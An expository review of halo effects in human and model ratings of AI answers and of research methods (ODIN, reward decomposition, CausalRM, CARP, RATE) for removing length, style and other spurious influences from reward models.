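θₙ − (1 − xⱼ)(δᵢ + τᵢₖ) − xⱼ(δ* + τ*ₖ) − ηⱼ

Here θ is the student's ability, δ the difficulty of the criterion, τ an adjustment for each step on the scale and η the rater's severity. The starred terms describe the general standard. The difficulty of each criterion matters for a normal rater (x = 0), while all criteria are equally difficult for a halo rater (x = 1). The software estimates the probability that each rater belongs to the halo group.

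Eckes and Jin applied the model to a German language exam for international university applicants. In one of their datasets, essay structure had a difficulty of −0.87 and the description of a chart or table had a difficulty of 0.92. If we ignore the step adjustments, a normal rater of average severity choosing between two neighbouring marks for a student with an ability of 1 would give the higher mark 87% of the time for structure but only 52% for description. A halo rater of the same severity would give it 73% of the time for both.

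Eckes and Jin report that the model put more than 99% of raters in the correct group in Jin and Chiu's simulations. When Jin and Chiu applied it to three real datasets, they found illusory halo even among experienced raters, though it was less likely when there were more criteria.

The results from the German exam were much weaker. In the first dataset, 18 raters scored essays by 307 students on three criteria. Only one rater seemed likely to belong to the halo group, and the estimate was too uncertain to support any conclusion. In the second, 12 raters scored essays by 206 students on nine criteria, and the model identified three halo raters with reasonable confidence. But allowing for halo changed students' ranks by only about one place on average and didn't improve the model's fit to either dataset. On one of the three measures of fit, the simpler model was clearly better for the second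 dataset.

Eckes and Jin suggest two reasons to be cautious about these weak results. Raters scored only about 30 to 36 essays each on average, far fewer than in a real exam, and many of the criteria were similarly difficult. In that case, normal raters also give similar marks across criteria, so the model has little basis for distinguishing them from raters who show a halo effect.

A more basic limitation is that the equation gives each student a single ability, so it can't represent a student who argues well but has a poor vocabulary. It identifies halo raters mainly by whether their marks differ on average between criteria. A rater who bases every score on a general impression of the essay, but always takes one mark off for description, would probably count as normal despite not judging the qualities separately. Another rater might accurately recognise each student's strengths and weaknesses,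 yet look like a halo rater because they find all the criteria equally demanding on average.

The model also treats halo as a fixed property of a rater, which may be wrong. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is halo error a property of the rater*, found that a rater's halo errors were moderately stable when the people and behaviour being rated stayed the same, but average stability was 0.20 when the behaviour changed and 0.18 when the people changed as well. Noisy measures of halo would also lower these figures, but removing a few "halo raters" may still not solve the problem.

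*Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) extends the mixture approach to assessments marked on screen, where the software records how long each rating takes, providing evidence beyond the scores themselves. Three identical scores given within seconds more plausibly reflect a general impression than three separate assessments. Feedback platforms could easily record the same information. However, speed can also reflect experience, and spending longer on an answer doesn't guarantee independent judgments. Nisbett and Wilson's students showed a halo effect even after watching the instructor for seven minutes.

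### Does halo matter if we only want an overall score?

A developer who only needs to know which answer is better might not mind if halo makes the separate scores less distinct. Cannon and Cipriani similarly argued that halo in students' evaluations of their teachers hides a teacher's particular strengths and weaknesses, but that we can still use the evaluations to tell good teachers from bad ones.

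Michela (2022) replies in *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching* that this assumes the general impression is accurate. He accepts that halo may sometimes improve ratings when supervisors evaluate employees, because supervisors know a lot about the job and the worker. But he cites reviews that found students' ratings don't reflect how well they were taught. In one experiment he describes, students randomly assigned to active learning learned more than students in traditional lectures but rated their teaching lower. In another study, researchers asked students how likely it was that their instructor owned a pet tiger or had tears with magical healing powers. Answers to such questions correlated at 0.23 with the overall rating of the instructor.

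In the medicines example, a pharmacist's general impression of an answer probably reflects its accuracy, and may even correct for a careless score on one line of the form. A layperson's impression may depend mainly on how confident the answer sounds. In that case, the halo effect introduces the same error into every score, and averaging the scores won't remove it.

In Jin and Chiu's simulations, ignoring halo biased the estimates for criteria and raters but not for students. Their equation assumes that halo raters fail to distinguish the criteria but still respond to the same ability θ as everyone else, so their general impression is sound. The simulations therefore don't cover a rater whose impression depends on something irrelevant.

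### From rating forms to preference labels

The research applies most directly to datasets with several scores for each answer. In UltraFeedback, for example, truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63. Some of this could be true halo, since better models probably write answers that are more truthful and better at following instructions. Some could be illusory halo, if GPT-4's overall judgement of an answer influenced both scores. Random errors in the scores could also make the correlation look weaker than it is. We can't tell from the correlation alone which of these explanations is right.

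Illusory halo makes it harder to separate truthfulness from clarity, because an answer that is clear but false also gets a high truthfulness score. A reward model trained on the truthfulness scores will then learn to reward clarity as if it were truthfulness. Subtracting the average of all the scores from each one wouldn't fix this, because it would also remove whatever the qualities really have in common.

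Most preference data record a single choice per comparison, so there are no separate scores to correlate when calculating a halo index. A halo effect could still occur when the choice concerns a specific quality. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, for instance, a pleasant tone could affect raters' judgments of harm, much as the instructor's manner affected ratings of his appearance.

The halo effect is only an analogy when raters choose the better answer overall, because that choice is supposed to reflect an overall impression and there is no separate rating for the impression to distort. One rater may choose an answer because its confident tone makes them think it is accurate, while another may choose it just because they enjoy the tone. Both produce the same label, although only the first rater's reasoning involves something like a halo effect.

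Most of these studies also concern people rating other people, but Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to rating answers. Male students scored an essay substantially higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, especially if the essay was poor. However, the misleading cue in that experiment came from outside the text, whereas tone and layout are part of the answer.

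There is some evidence that people can separate qualities when comparing AI answers. *Multi-Crit* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge answers about images, collects human preferences separately for each criterion. For every pair of criteria, it includes cases in which people preferred one answer on the first criterion and the other answer on the second. Raters who judged everything by a general impression would rarely do this except by mistake. A partial halo effect could still make the raters' preferences more consistent across criteria than the answers deserve.

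### Do models show halo effects too?

Replacing people with models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues had models rate hypothetical job applicants on several competencies, and added information irrelevant to the job, such as extracurricular activities or images from social media. This information affected the ratings, and images affected them more than text did. This is experimental evidence of a halo effect, though hiring differs from judging answers, and irrelevant facts about an applicant are easier to define than irrelevant features of an answer.

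A vague criterion may make a rater's judgements harder to separate. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn that when researchers don't define a quality precisely, a model may rate surface features such as fluency or promotional language instead. If a developer asks the same model to rate "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" without defining either, both scores could end up measuring fluency. This would resemble the salient dimension pattern, but the wording of the request would be the cause. Camuffo and colleagues recommend describing concretely what each point on the scale means.

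More specific questions seem to help. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* evaluates answers to legal questions by scoring accuracy and relevance separately from coverage of the required points. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with expert judgments, compared with 0.35 when a model gave a single overall score. We can't attribute the whole improvement to separating the qualities, because the method also extracts specific requirements for each question from a reference answer, which reduces the judge's need to rely on how convincing an answer sounds.

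### Which rating designs reduce halo?

The most direct approach is to have different people rate different qualities, so that a rater's score for clarity can't affect their score for truthfulness. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015), in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, compared six groups of raters who scored the same kind of student essay. Eckes and Jin summarise the results as evidence that assigning different qualities to different raters may reduce illusory halo compared with having one rater score everything.

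Having a different rater score each quality costs more and doesn't remove the halo effect completely. If a confident tone makes one rater think that an answer is accurate and another think that it is helpful, their scores will still be correlated. Using models as raters makes this design much cheaper, because a developer can request each score in a separate conversation. This stops one score from influencing the next, but the same misleading text can still affect all of them.

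A cheaper option is to change the order of the work. *Procedures in employment psychology* recommends rating everyone on one quality before moving on to the next, which lessens the influence of the rater's general attitude towards each person. A rater of AI answers could check the truthfulness of 50 answers and then score their clarity. The order of criteria on the form can also matter. Kim's *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect* found that when trained raters scored essays written in a foreign language, changing this order could reduce the halo effect for the group as a whole.

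Concrete questions should also leave less room for a general impression to influence ratings. According to reviews cited by Michela, halo should be weaker when items concern counts, amounts or specific events than when raters have to interpret what they observed. For example, "Does the answer state the maximum daily dose?" should be less prone to halo than "Is the answer trustworthy?" But it measures something narrower, so a developer would need many such questions and a way to combine them.

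Describing each point on a rating scale in detail does not reliably prevent halo effects. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* discusses an older study of ten nursing homes that used such scales. Independent raters agreed significantly with each other, but their ratings still showed halo effects and were too lenient. High agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that they judged each quality separately, since they may all have responded to the same misleading feature.

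The best protection, when possible, is to hide whatever creates the impression. Nisbett and Wilson made this point about blind review, where they thought even virtuous reviewers' assurances of independence deserved suspicion. For the medicines question, a developer could extract each factual claim, rewrite it in plain language and have a pharmacist check it without seeing the original answer. The pharmacist's verdict then couldn't depend on the bullet points or the confident tone. Other raters could judge the complete answer for clarity, since layout is a legitimate part of that judgement.

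## Can a learned reward be split into a prompt-free and a prompt-dependent part?

If a developer can't hide an answer's confident tone from raters, they can still try to remove its influence from the reward model trained on the raters' choices. Some methods remove the effect of one named feature, usually length. Others estimate how much of the reward gap between two answers stays the same when the prompt changes, or train the reward model to represent wanted and unwanted information separately.

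### Taking out a named feature

Length was an early target because it is easy to count. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict the preference labels through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. An extra term then pulls the outputs apart:

extra loss = |ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

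Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Training makes the length score correlate with length as strongly as possible and removes any correlation between length and the quality score. The developer then discards the length score and uses the quality score for reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues report that this almost eliminates the correlation between reward and length. Because a judge biased toward long answers could skew the results, they trained policies with many different settings and compared the best results at each answer length. Their method did better than subtracting a fixed penalty for every token.

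But zero correlation is a demanding requirement. In the earlier example, every extra hundred words about the medicines typically brings one more useful warning, so longer answers are usually better. Yet a quality score that has no correlation with length has to rate a typical 300-word answer with three warnings about the same as a typical 100-word answer with one. The longer answer gains only if it has more warnings than its length would predict. That may be a sensible way to discourage padding, but it also removes credit for the information that longer answers usually contain.

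A reward can also depend on a feature with which it has zero correlation. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus to 200-word answers but not to answers of 100 or 300 words. If the three lengths are equally common, the bonus has no correlation with length, yet changing an answer's length from 100 to 200 words still raises its score.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, therefore use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps predict another and is zero only if they are independent. They record the unwanted feature for each pair, such as which answer is longer, and train a small network to predict it from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers. They train the reward model to predict the preference labels while making the unwanted feature as hard as possible for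 that network to predict. They applied the method to length, formatting and sycophancy, and report that it consistently outperformed earlier methods.

Requiring independence can harm a reward model even more than requiring zero correlation. In our 90-to-10 dataset, the correct answer was longer in 90 of 100 comparisons. If a reward model represented correctness perfectly, the small network could use that representation to predict which answer was longer with 90% accuracy. Training would therefore penalise the reward model for representing correctness.

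Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for length during evaluation instead. Dubois and colleagues use a regression in which the terms for the model, the length and the instruction add up to the log odds that the judge prefers the model's answer. If those terms are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, the predicted win rate is σ(0.8), or 69%. Setting the length term to zero reduces it to σ(0.2), or 55%.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* warns that a shortage of short answers may have distorted this correction in one of its results, because the training method made answers 1,883 characters longer on average. It suggests prompting such models for both shorter and longer answers.

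### What stays when the prompt changes

These methods can remove a feature only after someone has named it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, instead look for everything in a reward gap that doesn't depend on the prompt. They first tested an open reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of the datasets used to train it. They replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the dataset and recalculated the reward gaps. The gaps still centred on their original values.

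This is surprising, since neither answer about the two medicines helps someone who asked about French verbs. The test shows that this model's reward gaps depend mainly on the answers, but not that the model rewards the wrong things. You can often infer the question from the answer, and a false claim about a drug is false whatever the prompt. It also isn't clear what reward gap a good model should give between two irrelevant answers.

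*RMGAP* (2026) provides a more informative test, because its alternative prompts all make sense for the answers. A language model wrote a prompt to suit each of four answers that differed in style. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, which suits a formal, terse answer, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a casual, wordy one. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored about 70% on average, and an older Skywork model scored 65%. Recent reward models seem to use the prompt, at least when it describes the kind of answer the user wants.

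### Defining the prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues assume that every reward is a sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-free part r₂ depends only on the answer, while the prompt-dependent part r₁ can change with the prompt. Reward gaps split the same way, into Δr₁ and Δr₂. The split isn't unique, because we can add any function of the answer to one part and subtract it from the other without changing the total reward. Interactions make it even harder to choose a split, as the conciseness example showed.

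Mao and colleagues base r₂ on the probability of choosing each answer, averaged over all prompts, rather than on the answer's average reward. They use an extreme example to show why. One answer scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and zero on the rest, while a second answer scores zero on those rare prompts and one on all the others. The average rewards are 1,000 and 0.999, even though the second answer wins on 99.9% of prompts. Probabilities can't exceed one, so no single prompt can dominate their average.

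They then set two conditions on the labels that each part would produce by itself:

- Labels from the prompt-dependent part should carry no information about the reward model's average preference, meaning its choice probability for a pair averaged over prompts.
- Labels from the prompt-free part should carry as much information about this average preference as about the model's preferences for particular prompts.

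Mao and colleagues prove that the second condition holds whenever r₂ depends only on the answer. But the two conditions together still allow a useless solution. If the prompt-dependent gap is infinitely positive for every pair and prompt, and the prompt-free gap is infinitely negative, each part's label is constant. A constant label carries no information about anything, so both conditions hold.

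To rule this out, the team also requires labels from the prompt-dependent part to have as much *entropy* as possible, which means that across the dataset they should be as unpredictable as a fair coin. They prove that we can meet all these requirements by finding, for each pair of answers, the prompt-free gap d that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(Δr(x) − d) = 1/2

Once we subtract d, neither answer has an advantage on average, and any remaining preference depends on the prompt.

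But this solution is not unique. Suppose the reward model's average preference is the same for two pairs of answers. We could adjust d so that the prompt-dependent part favours the first answer 60% of the time in one pair and 40% in the other. Across the two pairs, its labels would still be evenly divided and carry no information about the average preference. The information conditions therefore don't require balancing each pair separately, though doing so is a natural choice.

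### Three prompts and one pair of answers

Suppose the reward gap between two answers is 2 for one prompt, 1 for another and −0.5 for a third, with the prompts weighted equally. The average in the formula falls as d rises, so we can find d by *binary search*, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. The average is 0.66 at d = 0, which is too high, and 0.28 at d = 2, which is too low. It is 0.47 at d = 1 and 0.57 at d = 0.5, so d lies between 0.5 and 1. The search ends at about 0.85, slightly above the three gaps' ordinary average of 0.83.

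| Reward gap | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-dependent gap | Share choosing the first answer on the prompt-dependent gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 75.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 53.6% |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | −1.35 | 20.5% |

The last column averages 50%, as the formula requires.

Solving for each pair separately can give gaps that no set of prompt-free scores could produce, although r₂ was supposed to be such a score. Suppose answer A beats answer B by 5 on the first of three prompts and ties with it on the other two, while B beats answer C by 5 on the second prompt and ties with it on the others. Each of these pairs has a prompt-free gap of about 1.05, so the gap between A and C should be about 2.10. Solving for A and C directly gives about 3.95, because A beats C by 5 on the first two prompts and ties with it on the third. Ordinary averages of the gaps would add up correctly,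 but they have the problem with extreme values that Mao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Which prompts should we average over?

The prompt-free gap also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Mao and colleagues want to weight each prompt by how likely it is to have led to these two answers. If they have access to the model that generated the answers, they can calculate this from its word probabilities. Otherwise, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the other prompts they sample.

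Suppose the reward model's scores stay the same, but the original prompt gets a weight of 80% and the other two get 10% each. If the original prompt has the reward gap of 2, the prompt-free gap rises from 0.85 to 1.71. If it has the gap of −0.5, the prompt-free gap falls to −0.17, so the "prompt-free" preference switches to the other answer.

If the original prompt gets all the weight, the prompt-free gap equals the whole reward gap and the prompt-dependent gap is zero. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. They reason that when a pair of answers comes with only one prompt, no other prompt can be used to confirm that the preference depends on the prompt, so it is safer to treat the preference as prompt-free.

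Calculating the weights exactly could easily give the original prompt almost all the weight, leaving almost nothing in the prompt-dependent part. This is because a model is vastly more likely to write a detailed answer about two medicines when someone has asked about those medicines than when someone has asked about French verbs. The fixed weights avoid this problem, but the team assumed them rather than measuring them.

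### Using the split to choose training pairs

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to decide which pairs to train on. This gap is the prompt-free reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, so a large positive value means that the reward model already scores the chosen answer much higher regardless of the prompt. At each step, the method divides pairs into two groups by this gap, trains on the group with the lower values, and returns the other pairs to the dataset, where they can be considered again a limited number of times.

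One experiment used a version of SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments, arranged so that the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap rose quickly in pairs where the longer answer won and fell in the others, which suggests that the reward model was learning to reward length. The new method, which trained more often on pairs where the shorter answer won, reached 55.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 50.6% for ordinary training. This improvement makes sense because the pairs where the shorter answer won serve the same purpose as the discordant pairs in our earlier example.

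In another experiment, the team copied half of the SHP pairs and reversed the labels on the copies. To each copied prompt they added an instruction that justified the reversed label, such as to give the shortest possible answer if the longer one had originally won. For a reward model that ignored the prompt, the labels would contradict each other. Ordinary training reached 46.4% accuracy on the mixture, compared with 52.0% on the original pairs alone. The new method reached 51.6% on the mixture. But the team explains that the method did this by prioritizing the original pairs, so the result is weak evidence that the model learned to follow the added instructions.

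Both experiments used a small model with 1 billion parameters, and its accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The results with larger models are more convincing. The next table compares the method with ordinary training and with RRM, a method from Liu and colleagues that adds answers from other prompts.

| Base model and training data | Ordinary training | RRM | Mao and colleagues |
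|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 300,000 pairs from a mixed dataset | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B, same dataset | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, SHP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

These are average RewardBench accuracies over three runs. The team chose the best-performing settings for its own method, but accuracy varied by only about two points across the settings it compared, so that choice can't explain the whole gain. With reward models trained on SHP, the new method also selected better answers. When Llama-3-8B wrote 32 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, choosing among them with the new reward model gave a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 41.1% for RRM and 35.8% for ordinary training.

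The gains don't show that the calculated split is accurate. Mao and colleagues simulated a reward that multiplied a length factor by a prompt factor, so their additive formula was wrong for it. The formula still gave lower prompt-free gaps to most of the pairs in which the shorter answer won. A rough measure of what the reward model scores highly regardless of the prompt seems to be enough to choose useful training pairs.

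### What happens to politeness?

If a polite answer scores 3 points higher than an insulting one on every prompt, the prompt-free gap is 3 and the prompt-dependent gap is always zero. A reward that used only the prompt-dependent part would therefore not penalize insults, which is the same problem we saw with Liu and colleagues' definition of an artifact.

Mao and colleagues call large prompt-free gaps a sign of strong prejudice, but they don't use the prompt-dependent part as a score. They explain that rewards may not be a sum of two parts, so the calculated values may be inaccurate. The politeness example is a reason not to use the prompt-dependent part as a score even if the values were exact.

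The method for choosing pairs could have a milder version of this problem. If a rater correctly chooses the polite answer and the reward model agrees, the pair has a large prompt-free gap and goes back to the dataset. If the rater clicks on the insult by mistake, the gap is very negative and the pair gets priority. The method can't distinguish a useful exception from a labelling error. The RewardBench results don't suggest serious harm, since accuracy on its safety questions rose from 0.67 to 0.81 for the Llama model trained on the mixed dataset. But whether to refuse a request depends heavily on the prompt, so these questions may be a poor test of how the method affects the learning of universal virtues.

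The prompt-dependent part can also contain unwanted preferences. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compared rewards for identical answers when only a demographic attribute in the prompt changed. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave systematically higher rewards under the white and male versions of the prompts. A shift that is the same for every answer cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared. However, the size of the shift also depended on which version of the prompt the answer was originally written for. The reward model gave higher rewards to content tailored to the version it was scoring, and this preference doesn't cancel, so reinforcement learning can teach a model to give different groups different answers.

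### The term that cancels

A method that splits reward gaps can't detect a term that depends only on the prompt, because that term cancels. The term can still be useful, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* when they used reward models to choose the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. Developers face this task when they filter training data.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used scores from six reward models to select answers. The selected answers had an average human helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then generated other answers to each prompt and subtracted the average score of those answers from the original answer's score. This leaves the ranking of answers to the same prompt unchanged, but when they selected answers by the adjusted scores, average helpfulness fell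 for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The largest fall was for a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, even though its training loss did not constrain the prompt-only term. Answers to some prompts were better than answers to others, and the raw scores evidently reflected some of this difference. Subtracting each prompt's average to make a reward "cleaner" may therefore remove useful information.

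### Learning two representations

Other researchers try to separate the wanted and unwanted information before the reward model calculates a score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present InfoRM, which compresses the internal representation to keep what helps predict the labels and discard as much of the rest as possible. Li and colleagues object that this can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias. If chosen answers tend to be longer, length helps predict the labels, so compression may well keep it.

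CausalRM, the method Yang and colleagues use to separate "causal" from "non-causal" factors, extends this approach. It turns the reward model's representation of a prompt and answer into two compressed parts and trains them as follows:

1. One output predicts the labels from the causal part alone. Its score becomes the reward.
2. A second output, the *adversary*, learns to predict the labels from the non-causal part.
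3. The training signal from the adversary changes sign before it reaches the network that creates the two parts, so this network learns to remove whatever helped the adversary.
4. A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts together, which discourages the network from simply throwing information away.

Nothing in this procedure identifies length as non-causal. If length predicts the labels, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction step still needs information about length, so that information can end up in the part that determines the reward. *ODIN* cites earlier work showing that a model can't learn to separate factors without supervision unless we build in assumptions about the model and the data. It solves this by counting the words in each answer, while CausalRM has only the preference labels.

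Even so, CausalRM performed well when Yang and colleagues planted a misleading feature in HH-RLHF. In the training data, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, 68% of pairs had the phrase in only one answer, and that answer was the chosen one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to chosen and rejected answers equally often. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% without the phrase in training and test data to 59.2% with it, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%.

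InfoRM lost 4.0 points in the same test, so compression may explain much of the improvement. The paper treats the phrase as an example of sycophancy, but a stock opening doesn't flatter the user or agree with their opinions. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether CausalRM would resist flattery.

Yang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a language model on maths problems. Its final answers were correct 66.9% of the time before reinforcement learning, 67.8% after training with an ordinary reward model and 74.0% after training with CausalRM. This is good evidence that CausalRM is a better reward model for maths, because final answers can be checked without relying on a judge's preferences. Accuracy fell to 48.0% with InfoRM, whereas Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM consistently improved on an ordinary reward model when GPT-4 compared the resulting answers. How well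 these methods work may depend heavily on the task or the implementation.

CausalRM's rewards for chosen maths answers also hardly varied with length, while the other reward models tended to give longer answers lower rewards. But better accuracy and rewards that vary less with length don't show that the two parts contain what their names suggest. To check that, we would want to test whether a separate classifier could recover an answer's length, or the planted phrase, from the causal part.

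### Guessing the question from the answer

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the prompt as the missing supervision. Their method, CARP, is based on the idea that if an answer addresses a prompt, we should be able to reconstruct the prompt's meaning from the answer.

They collected 20,000 prompts that already had one answer each and had three language models each write one more. A sparse autoencoder turned each answer into a list of features, and they trained a *prompt decoder* to predict the prompt's embedding from that list. Because the target embedding is the same for all four answers to a prompt, the decoder should learn to rely on what the answers share and ignore differences in style. A lower squared error from the decoder then indicates that an answer matches its prompt better.

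Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each chosen answer to be either longer or more sycophantic while keeping its factual content. The decoder's error was lower for the original than for the rewrite 87.7% of the time. This figure was 79.3% for a decoder trained on only one answer to each of the 20,000 prompts, and 83.3% for one trained on one answer to each of 80,000 prompts. Training on several answers to the same prompt was therefore more useful than training on the same number of answers to different prompts.

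The decoder's error did not predict which of the two original answers people had chosen. The chosen answer had the lower error 48.7% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the decoder isn't just copying the labels and may provide information the labels lack. A less favourable explanation is that both answers in a typical pair are on topic, so the decoder's error has little to do with what makes one of them better. The result also fits poorly with their argument that CARP strengthens the effect of the prompt's intention, which assumes that chosen answers usually match the prompt better. In the training data, chosen answers had only slightly lower errors than rejected ones.

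CARP uses the decoder's error to adjust the training loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

Here, s is the decoder's error and k sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the current reward gap is 0.8. If the chosen answer matches the prompt better than the rejected one and the added term is −0.5, the gradient on the scores is 37% larger than in ordinary training. If the chosen answer matches the prompt worse and the term is +0.5, the gradient is 31% smaller. The reward model therefore learns more from labels that agree with the decoder.

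This causes trouble when the right response is a refusal. If a user asks how to make a weapon, dangerous instructions match the prompt very well, while a refusal can look off topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the extra term when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a threshold. CARP then treats those pairs, about 7% of the training set, as ordinary preference data.

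| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, 2-billion-parameter model | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| All questions, 9-billion-parameter model | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| Safety questions, 2-billion-parameter model | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.1% |
| Safety questions, 9-billion-parameter model | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |

Even with this exception, CARP did worse than ordinary training on the safety questions. The exception depends only on the difference between the two errors, not on whether the request is dangerous, so it would also apply if a rater picked a charming but irrelevant answer over a useful one, which is the kind of label CARP should discount.

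CARP seems to reduce reliance on length. When Lu and colleagues compared a lengthened version of an answer with a shortened one, an ordinary reward model scored the same kind of version higher about three quarters of the time, while CARP scored each kind higher about half the time. In 64% of comparisons, CARP also scored a long answer that stayed on topic above one that drifted, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. But the practical benefit was small. When the 9-billion-parameter reward models selected the best of eight answers, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the raw win rate unchanged.

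An answer can also be on topic but wrong. Both answers about the two medicines make it easy to guess the question, so the prompt decoder would give little reason to prefer the correct one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may reward relevant but false answers, and rely on the preference labels to teach the reward model about factual accuracy. If the raters missed the error in the long answer, CARP is unlikely to correct for their mistake.

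## What happens to preferences when one feature of an answer is rewritten?

If an editor turns the bullets in the long medicines answer into paragraphs without changing the words, the two versions form a *counterfactual pair*. They differ in one feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else, so comparing how raters respond to them tests whether the raters' preference depends on that feature.

We can show raters the original and rewritten answers side by side, or compare each with the same rival answer. *DynaCF* (2026) takes the second approach with reward models. It neutralises formatting, wordiness or tone in the chosen answer, leaves the rejected answer alone, and records how much the reward gap changes and whether the preference flips. These two measures can give different results. For example, a fall in the gap from 0.8 to 0.3 is larger than a fall from 0.2 to −0.1, but only the second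 flips the preference.

A rewrite usually changes more than the feature it targets. Researchers need thousands of pairs, so language models do most of the rewriting. *VoirDire* (2026) splits the measured difference between two versions into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other unintended changes, and random noise from the judge. The noise averages out over many pairs, but unintended changes may not.

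### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o fixes typos even when told to change only the target feature. To see how much this matters, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of beginning with a vowel on a reward model's score. The true effect should be about zero.

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, has GPT-4o rewrite an answer to change one feature, then rewrite the result to change it back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. One review full of typos began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite began with "It" again, still had no typos, and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is zero. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have suggested that the vowel lowers the score by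 two points.

RATE always compares the first rewrite with the second and leaves the original out. If the original had the feature, its estimate is

r(x, second rewrite) − r(x, first rewrite)

and if the original lacked the feature, the sign is reversed. Averaging over many answers gives the feature's effect. As the team planted more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

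Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading reward models. RATE found much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than a simple comparison of answers with and without each feature. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One reward model, designed to correct several biases, had improved less on length than the simple comparison implied.

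### When the correction fails

RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriting errors must be the same, on average, whichever way the rewriter changes the feature, and their effect on the reward must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it.

Two examples of measuring the effect of positive sentiment, from Reber and colleagues' appendix, show the first assumption holding fairly well in the first case and failing in the second. In the first, the original answer asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When GPT-4o made it more positive, it also answered the question, and the answer stayed in the second rewrite. In the second, the original listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to do. GPT-4o made it negative by saying what the degree is *unable* to do, then reversed this in the second rewrite.

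| Example | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Task rabbit | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | +0.031 | +0.014 |
| Criminal justice degree | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | +0.068 | +0.070 |

(The first row comes from a different reward model, whose scores have a different scale.)

RATE removes more than half of the apparent effect in the task rabbit example, because both rewrites answer the question. It removes none of the effect in the degree example, because only the negative version has the altered meaning. The reward probably fell because the answer had become wrong, but RATE's estimate counts that fall as an effect of sentiment.

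Length has the same problem. A model tends to add claims when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The number of claims therefore tends to rise and fall with length, and rewriting twice can't separate the two.

The second assumption fails when features interact. Suppose bullets add 0.3 to the reward of a clean answer but nothing to one full of typos. RATE's estimate will be 0.3 even if most answers in the dataset are full of typos, because GPT-4o has cleaned up both versions of each answer. RATE therefore measures preferences between texts that the rewriting model has cleaned up, and another model might clean them up differently. Directions for a concept such as repetition similarly depended on which model wrote the examples.

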